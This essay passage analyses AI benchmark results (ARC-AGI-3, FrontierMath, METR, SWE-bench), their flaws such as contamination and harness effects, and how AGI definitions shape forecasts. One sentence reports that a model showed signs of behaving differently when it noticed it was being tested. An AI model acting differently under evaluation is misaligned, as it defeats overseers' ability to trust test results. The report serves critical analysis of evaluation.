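| July | Claude Opus 5 | Official leaderboard | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard harness | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

A model that finished only the first level of every five-level game, in as many moves as people, would score 6.7%. The best model in March scored 0.50%, less than a tenth of that. The July result comes from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) and the September results from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

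A harness is the software that connects a model to the game and determines what it retains between moves. In the standard harness, Astra retained only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI built for its models, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning and condense long histories. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter and no extra reasoning, 34 points more than in the standard harness with maximum reasoning. OpenAI had reported a similar effect with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). With those settings, the model scored 38.3%, according to The Decoder, though not in the official test environment.

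Testing with the adapter is arguably fairer for comparing models with people, since the volunteers could remember their earlier moves and the reasons for them. Playing in the standard harness is more like losing your memory after every move and relying on a notebook. The standard harness is better for comparing companies, because it treats all their models alike, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to cope with it. Many reports, including one by TNW, compare Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but Astra used the adapter and Sol used the standard harness. In the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%.

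With the adapter, Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their lead in efficiency even after machines could finish the games. The baseline is the median finisher, though, and a hyperhuman system would have to beat the best one. The adapter run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while the volunteers cost about $13 per attempt before bonuses.

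ARC Prize says it is "not claiming that it is AGI", because the games have fixed rules and goals, and real life mostly doesn't. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026), however, reports OpenAI's view that Astra likely marks the onset of AGI, which the company's charter defines by economically valuable work. No score on puzzle games can establish AGI by that definition, because the games don't measure how well a machine would do as an accountant or a nurse.

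### Research mathematics

Tier 4 of Epoch AI's FrontierMath consists of research-level problems whose answers a computer can check. When it launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of 50 problems. In September 2026 Astra scored 97.6%, and it then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the score as 98%.

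The two percentages come from different versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch AI published a corrected set with 43 problems in Tier 4, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Dropping seven problems would have raised the early score by only about a percentage point. Corrected answers might have raised the older models' scores more, but those models would have needed nearly 40 corrections in their favor to catch up with Astra.

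The score is the share of problems solved, not a rank among mathematicians. Few people, if any, could solve all 43, because mathematicians specialise. But somebody knew the answer to each problem before the machine tried it, so even a perfect score can't show that a machine can find new mathematics.

Open problems are better evidence for that. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, an old problem about networks. In November 2026 the blogger Zvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, mentioned a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, produced with Claude and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. People would still have to confirm that the statement it proves is the Riemann hypothesis.

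### Longer tasks

METR measures a task's length by how long it takes skilled people. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. A later correction lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. By May 2026, METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours, because it considered longer measurements unreliable with the tasks it had.

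METR updated its tests in November 2026 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). The new suite includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that would take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

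On the 50% measure, a model with a one-week horizon still fails half of the tasks that take a person a week, so few employers would let it do one unsupervised. The horizon also measures how long the work takes a person, not how well the machine does it compared with the best person.

### Where models still do badly

METR's update also included tasks that require judgment. Models designed new tests of AI, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models also graded philosophical arguments, and did worse than people. Newsroom America gives a plausible reason for the difference. Reinforcement learning works well for code and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but is harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a research direction, where success may take months to show. Computer-marked tests therefore tend to cover the abilities that are easiest to train.

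In a small study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the research questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both resulting papers.

Everyday office work is harder to assess. OSWorld 2.0 tests how well a model can operate a computer, and at launch the rate of full completion was 20.6%. OpenAI now reports 72.6% for Astra, at roughly 40 minutes a task, but that figure may include partial credit, which can give a model 80% for doing four of a task's five steps. The two figures therefore don't show that full completion has more than tripled.

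Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks in general exaggerate what models can do at work. He cites internal data from OpenAI and Google, where AI completes much shorter tasks than METR's results suggest. The length of tasks that AI could complete at OpenAI with an 80% success rate also grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart predicted.

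Naam attributes the gap to benchmark designers preferring tasks with a clear right answer, which are less common in real work. That probably explains much of it, but internal data also depend on which jobs employees give to AI and how well they explain them, so employees may account for some of the gap. Naam's data are a better guide than benchmarks to what these companies currently get from AI, but a worse guide to the most that AI could do.

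### Ten abilities and a zero

Because models can be excellent at one thing and hopeless at another, Dan Hendrycks and his colleagues proposed measuring a whole profile. *A Definition of AGI*, which they published in October 2025, calls a machine an AGI if it matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They took their ten equally weighted domains from a psychological theory of human abilities:

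- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- reasoning about new problems
- working memory
- storing long-term memories
- retrieving them accurately
- vision
- hearing
- speed

GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing long-term memories, because it couldn't keep learning from experience after training.

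Developers can partly make up for a model's poor memory by giving it very long inputs or a place to keep notes. For example, better handling of Astra's history added 37 points to its ARC-AGI-3 score. But that gain came from memory within one game, and it doesn't show that Astra has the much greater memory an employee needs to learn a job over six months.

### Contamination, faulty tests and Goodhart's law

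Landgrebe and Smith regard rising benchmark scores as the main empirical argument against their impossibility thesis, and they attack it on several grounds.

The first is contamination, where a test's questions or answers end up in the training data. Landgrebe and Smith cite a study that hid a wrong option in multiple-choice questions and found that some commercial models could guess what it said. Knowing the subject hardly helps anyone guess the wording of a wrong option, so the models had probably seen the questions. They also cite a review that covered 55 studies and found no method that detects contamination reliably in every case.

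Faulty tests and memorized solutions can make benchmark scores unreliable. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real projects, on which the best models scored close to 80%. In February 2026 OpenAI said it would stop reporting results on it. Its staff had examined 138 problems that a strong model kept failing and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected correct programs. They also found that models from several companies could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory.

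Both defects are good reasons to distrust the score. Memorised solutions inflate it, while tests that reject correct programs lower it. About 82 of the 500 problems had serious flaws, so even a perfect programmer might have scored well below 100%.

Landgrebe and Smith compare SWE-bench Verified with SWE-bench Pro, whose makers tried to prevent contamination by using code that wasn't public. Leading models scored about 23% on Pro at release, while comparable models scored more than 70% on Verified. Landgrebe and Smith admit that Pro's tasks were also longer and harder, but still call the contrast striking.

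That figure was out of date by the time Landgrebe and Smith published in October 2026. In July, OpenAI had reported that scores on SWE-bench Pro had risen to 80.3%. It also estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, but these can't explain the rise if both scores come from the same tasks. Even if the model passed every broken task without deserving to, it solved 50.3 out of the other 70 percentage points, or 72% of the sound tasks. At release, that share would have been only 33% even if every success had been on a sound task. Leaked solutions might explain some of the rise.

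Landgrebe and Smith also appeal to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Their best example is Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and pick the better one. Some companies privately tested many versions of a model there and published only the best result. If a company tests 20 equally good versions, and each rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the top-rated one will look about 19 points better than it is.

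Their most general objection is that a fixed test measures only how well a model does on tasks like those in the test. This applies less to ARC-AGI-3 than to most tests, because its makers had already run into the problem. While solving a puzzle from an earlier ARC test, Gemini 3 used that test's numerical codes for colours, although nobody had given it the codes or told it which test it was taking. The Foundation therefore made ARC-AGI-3's private games different from the public ones. It also distrusts harnesses built for particular games. One of these raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another.

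Landgrebe and Smith predict that machines will fail tests whose material their developers have kept out of training. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 count against this prediction. They could object that a company can still train a model on thousands of similar games, as the Foundation acknowledges. They could also object that games with fixed rules aren't complex systems in their sense. Both objections are reasonable, though the second makes their prediction harder to test.

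Landgrebe and Smith conclude that the audits weaken the evidence for general intelligence without providing evidence that it is impossible. A faulty programming test, for example, can't establish whether a model can program.

Comparisons between models have their own problems. OpenAI says its newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 5.5 points higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work, but IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) explains that one score covers 122 tasks and the other only 113. Models may also behave differently when they notice they are being tested, and Zvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than its predecessor.

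The choice of human comparison group can matter as much as the test. OpenAI said that GPT-4 had beaten 90% of people on the American bar exam. One Useful Thing's *Superhuman?* cites a later analysis that put it at the 69th percentile of all candidates and the 48th percentile of those who passed, just below the median.

### Is human-level intelligence already here?

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in a February 2026 comment in Nature that human-level intelligence has already arrived. Their claim is easiest to defend if the standard is an ordinary person. No human is good at everything, and it would be odd to call a standard "human-level" if most humans failed it. By early 2026, chatbots could translate, program and explain science better than most adults.

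A month later, ARC-AGI-3 provided a strong objection to the claim that AI had reached human-level intelligence. The best models scored under 1% on it, while volunteers who finished a game typically took about eight minutes. If human-level intelligence includes learning simple new things as quickly as people do, AI didn't have it in February. The objection is much weaker now that Astra learns the same games in fewer moves than the typical person who finished them.

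Memory and reliability remain better objections. Morris and colleagues answered a similar claim in 2023 by saying that the models of the time were too unreliable, and the newest models still make different mistakes on different days. On a test of financial analysis, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts, according to OpenAI's figures in IBTimes UK. If every question were equally hard, it would have been right 91% of the time on a single attempt. We can't say whether the model is more reliable than human analysts without their scores on the same test.

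The claim in Nature is defensible under a modest definition but false under a demanding one. Under either definition, the claim does not imply that machines have overtaken the best humans at everything. For example, METR's staff still design better tests of AI than any model METR has tried.

### What a test can prove

A single success refutes the claim that no machine can do a particular thing. After Deep Blue beat Kasparov, nobody could say that computers would never beat a world chess champion, and a second match wouldn't have changed that. But the success has to be genuine, not the result of memorised answers.

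A failure shows that a particular machine doesn't always succeed, but no number of failures proves that every future machine will fail, so weak results can't establish the impossibility thesis. The thesis is also hard to refute with a single success, because a generally intelligent machine would have to succeed across whatever range of abilities the definition requires.

To show that a machine never fails at a kind of task, we would have to test it on every such task. A sample only limits how often it fails. Suppose it fails at a share p of all tasks of some kind. Its chance of getting through n randomly chosen tasks without a failure is

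(1 − p)ⁿ.

If a machine fails each task independently with probability p, its chance of passing all n tasks in a test is (1 − p)ⁿ. A machine that fails 1% of tasks would therefore pass a 300-task test about 4.9% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰), or about one time in 20. Statisticians usually use 5% as the cutoff, and setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, which they call the rule of three.

| Random tasks without a failure | Failure rate that remains possible |
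|---|---|
| 43, as many as in FrontierMath Tier 4 | 7% |
| 55, as many as the games in Astra's test | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Even these limits are too optimistic for real benchmarks, because the rule assumes that the tasks are a random sample of everything the machine is supposed to do. FrontierMath is not a random sample of mathematics, because its problems needed answers that a computer could check. That requirement excludes much of what mathematicians do, such as deciding which questions are worth asking.

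The same arithmetic applies to a list of abilities. Suppose we choose 300 abilities at random from a list of 10,000, and the machine beats the best human at all of them. There could still be about 100 abilities on the list where people win. Ruling this out would require testing every ability against the best person at it, enough times to exclude luck. That would be expensive but possible for a short list, and impossible for "everything", because that list has no end.

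Small samples of failures need the same caution. If an AI system's papers satisfied the original authors three times out of four, the authors would still reject both papers one time in 16 in a two-paper study like that of Kirgis and colleagues.

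## How the definition of the endpoint changes forecasts

Two people can expect the same machines in the same years and still give dates for AGI that are decades apart, because they define AGI differently. One may mean a program that does most office work as well as a typical employee, and the other a machine that outperforms every surgeon, plumber and comedian at their own work. One long-running survey of AI researchers shows how large this effect can be, because it describes what sounds like the same event in two ways.

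### Every task or every occupation

The research group AI Impacts has run this survey since 2016 among people who publish at leading AI conferences. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report on the edition of autumn 2023, which 2,778 researchers answered. They asked about two endpoints:

- **High-level machine intelligence** arrives "when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers".
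- **Full automation of labour** arrives when all occupations are fully automatable. An occupation qualifies when "unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers".

In both cases, respondents had to ignore work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. They also had to consider only whether machines could do the work, not whether anyone would adopt them.

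The combined forecast gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task by 2047. For every occupation, the date was 2116.

To get these dates, Grace and colleagues asked each person for three estimates, such as the years by which a milestone was 10%, 50% and 90% likely. They fitted a smooth curve to each person's estimates, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average reached 50%. That year isn't the median respondent's answer, and people who think the event may be centuries away can make it much later.

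The order of the two dates is odd. Machines that can do every task can do every task in every job, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. Zvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, asks whether respondents really expect people to have AI that does everything better than they do and then leave it unused for several generations.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that researchers surveyed in 2016 also, oddly, expected machines to be capable of every task before every occupation, and put full automation of labour 122 years away. The newest edition of the survey, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, was published in September 2026 and uses answers from December 2024. Its dates are 2042 for every task and 2098 for every occupation, according to a Hungarian press account, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

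| Year of the answers | Every task | Every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The gap has nearly halved since 2022, but it is still longer than most careers. Only about 10% of the researchers AI Impacts invited answered its newest survey. AI Impacts thinks people at the leading AI companies are under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences used to find respondents. The answers also predate all the test results of 2025 and 2026, so the same people might well give earlier dates today.

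Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap, but they suggest several possibilities:

- Only the people who were asked about tasks had to assume that science continues without major disruption.
- The people who were asked about occupations first estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named a job that they expected to be among the last to go. Thinking about particular jobs may have changed their answers.
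- Some people may think of physical work when they hear "occupations" but not when they hear "tasks".
- Some may have dated the adoption of machines, despite the instructions.

The assumption about science probably explains little of the gap between 2047 and 2116, because a respondent would add that many years only if they thought a very long disruption was likely. Physical work doesn't look like the main explanation either. When respondents named a job that would be among the last to be automated, they most often chose one in computing or mathematics (91 answers), followed by science (77). The effect of thinking about particular jobs is a more convincing explanation, for a reason related to the word "every".

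The format of the question also affects forecasts. Half of the respondents named the year in which a milestone would reach a given probability, while the other half gave the probability for a given year. For high-level machine intelligence, the first group's forecasts reached 50% after 17 years and the second group's after 34. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they give both equal weight.

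With so many forecasts available, people can quote the one they like. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* finds that writers have reported the date for tasks far more often than the date for occupations, and recommends combining the two into a single estimate, which makes selective quotation harder. Combining them makes sense if both questions describe the same event, but if respondents had different events in mind, the combined date is not a forecast of either one.

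Even specialists can mix up the definitions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, mentions the 69-year gap but describes high-level machine intelligence as the ability to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". That wording comes from an older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom. A reader would think the gap separates an easy endpoint from a hard one, when respondents were judging two hard ones.

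### The last ability sets the date

Suppose machines will match the best translators in 2028, the best accountants in 2032 and the best comedians in 2055. Two forecasters could agree on all three dates and still disagree by 27 years about when machines surpass people:

| Endpoint | Date |
|---|---|
| Any of the three abilities | 2028 |
| Most of them | 2032 |
| Every one of them | 2055 |

The date when machines exceed every human ability is the date when they exceed the last one. Progress in other abilities, such as translation and accounting, can't bring that date forward, and if machines never master one of the abilities, they never reach this endpoint.

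Uncertainty makes the delay longer. Suppose a forecaster's best guess for each ability is the start of 2040, with a bell curve around it and a standard deviation of five years. If the abilities are independent, the chance that machines have mastered all n of them by year t is F(t)ⁿ, where F(t) is the chance for one ability. The date when this chance reaches 50% depends on the length of the list:

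| Abilities on the list | 50% date for "every" |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2040 |
| 10 | 2047 |
| 100 | 2052 |
| 1,000 | 2056 |

The forecaster hasn't changed her mind about any single ability, and her date for "most" stays around 2040. Real abilities aren't independent, though. If a single breakthrough delivered all of them at once, the 50% date for "every" would also be 2040. Her date for "every" is therefore between 2040 and the one in the table.

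To answer a question about "every" task or job sensibly, people have to think of the hardest one. Respondents who had just named one of the last jobs to be automated were doing this, while those asked about tasks may have pictured a typical task. The rest of the survey supports this suspicion. Of 39 specific tasks, respondents expected machines to take longest to solve old open problems in mathematics, such as the Millennium Prize problems. They expected this to happen in 2050, 27 years away, which is three years after the date they gave for machines doing every task.

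About 250 people estimated a date for each specific task, so a difference of three years could be noise. But the date when machines can do every task should be later than the date for the hardest of any 39 tasks, and probably much later.

People may also be wrong about which ability machines will acquire last. If the claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis holds up, machines will have solved a Millennium Prize problem decades earlier than forecast. They will also have done so before any robot can wire a new house, which respondents expected to happen in 2040. Forecasts for "every" ability are more fragile than forecasts for "most" because they depend heavily on a guess about one ability.

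Some researchers avoid the problem by leaving out the hardest tasks. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey whose main definition required machines to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. Under that definition, the date doesn't depend on how long machines take to master the remaining tasks.

### Metaculus and an expert panel

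The forecasting website Metaculus, where anyone can register a prediction, uses lists of concrete tests instead. Its question about the first "weakly general" AI requires one system to:

- pass a text-only Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person
- score at least 90% on a test of common sense in which it has to work out what a pronoun refers to
- reach the 75th percentile of students in the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam
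- learn the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge* in under 100 hours of play and explore all 24 rooms

For the first "general AI system", the tests are harder:

- pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and sound, in front of judges who are trying to expose it
- assemble a model Ferrari from written instructions, with suitable robotic equipment
- average 90% on exam questions from many subjects, with at least 75% in each
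- solve 90% of a set of programming problems from job interviews at the first attempt

In July 2026 the median forecast on Metaculus was August 2028 for the weakly general system and October 2032 for the general one.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, questions a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters, who are people with excellent records at forecasting. For the survey in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), it defined AGI as a system on the market that meets two conditions:

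- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in the job. The professional's standard is that of 2025.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median year was 2050. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

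Each definition could admit a machine that the other excludes. A highly capable program without hands could qualify as AGI for the panel but would fail Metaculus's Ferrari test. A robot that passed all of Metaculus's tests might still be a poor lawyer, because legal work takes longer than an exam and has fewer clear answers.

Different people answered the two sets of questions, so the definitions may not account for the whole gap between 2032 and 2050. But the panel's superforecasters are probably more like the regulars on Metaculus than its AI experts are, and the superforecasters' date was only three years earlier than the experts'. That suggests most of the gap comes from the definitions.

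The details of a definition can affect a forecast as much as its main idea. Metaculus's definition of weakly general AI allows fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data. A model trained on most of the internet probably exceeds that limit, so it could answer every SAT question correctly and still not qualify. The 2028 date may therefore partly reflect forecasters' doubts about the rules.

The Forecasting Research Institute's own article also contains two definitions. A footnote describes AGI as a system that beats "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This is harder to meet than the main definition because it replaces the 90th percentile with the best human, but easier in that it doesn't require success in every occupation. A 2050 date quoted with the footnote's definition is probably attached to the wrong event.

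Forecasters can also agree on what AI must be able to do but disagree about whether it must be in use to count as AGI. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander gives a 50% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2034. He gives even odds that it will actually be doing half of them within another ten years. Someone who shared his views but required that level of use would forecast AGI around 2044.

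### What a chance of "never" does to a date

The panel's year of 2050 is a conditional forecast, because it assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. To find the overall chance, we have to include the possibility that it doesn't. Let q be the chance that an event never happens. Then

P(by year t) = (1 − q) × P(by year t, if it ever happens).

The same rule works with a cutoff at 2100. The panel's remaining 20% then covers both "never" and "after 2100":

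| Year | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance is 62.5%, since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. If the chance rises evenly between 2050 and 2065, that happens around 2057. The headline "Experts expect AGI by 2050" is therefore about seven years too early by the experts' own numbers.

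If q is above one half, there is no median date. With q = 0.6, for example, the overall chance of arrival rises towards 40% but never exceeds it. Someone who thinks AGI is probably impossible can still estimate when it would arrive if they are wrong, but that date isn't a forecast that it will arrive.

The figure of 40% is only approximate, because the person with the median answer to one question may not be the person with the median answer to the other. Imagine a panel of three:

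| Panellist | Chance of AGI before 2100 | Chance by 2050 if so | Overall chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20% | 90% | 18% |
| Ben | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Cleo | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 18% |

Multiplying the medians gives 40%, but the median overall chance is 18%. If the people who doubt that AGI will arrive also expect it late, the same person gives the median answer to both questions, and multiplying the medians gives the exact median overall chance. That pattern seems more natural than the one in the table, so 40% is probably not far off. The Forecasting Research Institute could check by multiplying each panellist's own answers before taking the median.

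In Müller and Bostrom's survey, published as *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), respondents could choose any year from 2012 to 5000 or tick a box marked "never". For a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence, the median answer was 2040 and the mean was 2081, because a few very late years pull up a mean. The median is the better summary for a question like this because it can include "never", if we count that as later than every year, while a mean can only include answers that give a year.

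### Deciding whether it has happened

A forecast needs a rule for deciding whether it came true, and even a careful rule can exclude the event people had in mind. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a question about when the American government would restrict the release of an AI system. On 12 June 2026, shortly after the survey closed, the government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. The suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models.

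A good rule is harder to write for a more extreme endpoint. Metaculus's fixed tests are fairly easy to check, but developers can train for them, and a test that looked like a sign of general intelligence in 2020 may no longer look like one by the time a machine passes it. A vote by experts can take new evidence into account, but the panel's question measures whether experts will agree, not whether AGI exists, so a panellist could be certain that AGI had arrived and still expect to be outvoted. The panel would also have to continue, with new members, until the 2090s.

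Experts disagree about whether AGI already exists. In October 2026, Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers about AGI, defined as systems that do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 22.3% said it already exists and another 24.3% expected it within two years, so nearly half expected it to exist by 2028.

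"Every ability" is the hardest endpoint to settle, because nobody can test an endless list. One workable rule would be to publish a finite list and challenge anyone to beat the system at something on it. If nobody had done so after a year, the organisers would announce that the system had reached the endpoint. This would still favour the machine where the best person didn't enter, so the prizes would have to be large.

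We can't yet check forecasts for 2050, but we can check how well forecasters predict earlier events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports one such test. The median expert predicted that the best model would score 33% on a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030, and a model reached that score soon after the survey closed. The institute concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress on benchmarks. This is some reason to expect AGI earlier than the panel does, but a weak one, because models improve faster on benchmarks than in real work.

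### Toner's proposal to drop the term

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, thinks people should stop using the term AGI. In an essay, she compares it to a cloud, which looks like a single thing from far away but is spread over a wide area once you are inside. When AI could only sort post or filter spam, "AGI" was a useful term for something far more capable. Today's systems meet some definitions and fall well short of others, so one listener may think of a current chatbot and another of a machine that could run civilisation without people.

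She adds that the choice of definition matters more because AI is excellent at some things and poor at others. This makes long gaps likely between the dates when a machine meets each definition, as in the example with translators, accountants and comedians. If AI improved evenly, from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a human, it would meet all the definitions at about the same time.

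Toner recommends naming the event that the speaker really cares about. Someone who expects a sudden change in the world could talk about one of these:

- AI that does all AI research without human help, which might lead to very rapid progress
- AI that adapts as well as people do, which might cause permanent mass unemployment
- AI that no longer needs humans for its energy or chips, and could therefore do without them
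- AI that is conscious or deserves moral consideration for some other reason

She suggests that people who only mean AI could become much better than it is now should say that, or use "superintelligence". That word is also vague, but she thinks it still refers to something far enough from current systems to be useful. One of her readers disagrees and says companies and commentators are already misusing it as they misused "AGI".

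Her diagnosis is right, but some of her replacement endpoints are just as hard to forecast. Nobody knows how to test whether a machine is conscious, and "as adaptable as humans" doesn't specify which humans or which kinds of change. Self-sufficient AI is a better endpoint, because we can ask what would happen to the power stations and chip factories if people stopped working in them. She also mentions measurable outcomes, such as a civilisation whose energy output grows tenfold every year.

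Defenders of a shared endpoint can reply that forecasts are only comparable if they are about the same thing. AI Impacts kept its wording for eight years, so we can tell that researchers moved their date for "every task" from 2061 to 2042. If the question had been rewritten for each survey to cover whatever seemed most important that year, nobody could tell whether researchers had changed their minds or were answering a different question. A government that wants to know how much time it has also needs a way to combine many people's forecasts.

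This is a good argument for keeping definitions fixed, but not for calling them all AGI. AI Impacts used the term "high-level machine intelligence" in its comparison, and an arbitrary label would have worked too. Forecasters could keep several fixed endpoints, ask the same people about all of them, and publish the dates together. It would be tedious but not difficult to keep asking about the old endpoints after their wording began to look dated.

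### How much probability for the impossibility thesis?

The probability a forecaster should give to the claim that no computer can be generally intelligent depends on how the endpoint is defined. If the machine must beat people at everything, the probability is 100%, because logic rules out such a machine. If it must match an ordinary adult at most cognitive tasks, the probability should be low. The brain shows that physical systems can do these tasks, none of the proposed proofs that computers can't do them succeeds, and machines already do many of them. A few per cent seems reasonable, to allow for a mistake in this reasoning or an unnoticed obstacle.

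AGI could be possible and still never arrive, because of a war, a permanent ban or a cost that nobody wants to pay, so q must be larger than the probability that AGI is impossible. A forecaster who gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 can give impossibility at most a 20% chance.

In the Cybernews poll, four researchers (3.9% of respondents) said that AGI can't be achieved. That percentage doesn't measure how likely they are to be right. Some of the other respondents may consider impossibility fairly likely without being convinced of it. The poll was also small, so it is only a rough guide to how rare the view is.

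Small values of q hardly change a forecast. The table takes the panel's conditional dates and shows how the 50% date moves as q grows:

| Chance that AGI never arrives | 50% date |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2050 |
| 5% | 2052 |
| 10% | 2053 |
| 20% | 2057 |
| 33% | 2065 |
| More than 50% | None |

Raising the probability of impossibility from 2% to 5% would therefore change the forecast very little. To change it much, a critic would need an argument strong enough to raise that probability to about 30%.

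People should also raise or lower their probability that AGI is impossible as evidence comes in. Suppose someone gave impossibility a 20% chance in 2019 and thought that fluent machine conversation was three times as likely if AGI was possible as if it wasn't. After ChatGPT, their odds against impossibility should have risen from 4 to 1 to 12 to 1, lowering the probability of impossibility to about 8%. Landgrebe and Smith, who had said that machines would never converse fluently, had even more reason to lower their confidence.

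Waiting has the opposite effect. If q is 5% today and AGI hasn't arrived by year t, the new value is

q / (q + (1 − q)(1 − F(t))),

where F(t) is the chance that AGI would have arrived by then if it ever does. On the panel's conditional dates, F is 75% in 2065. If there were still no AGI that year, the chance that it would never come should rise from 5% to about 17%.
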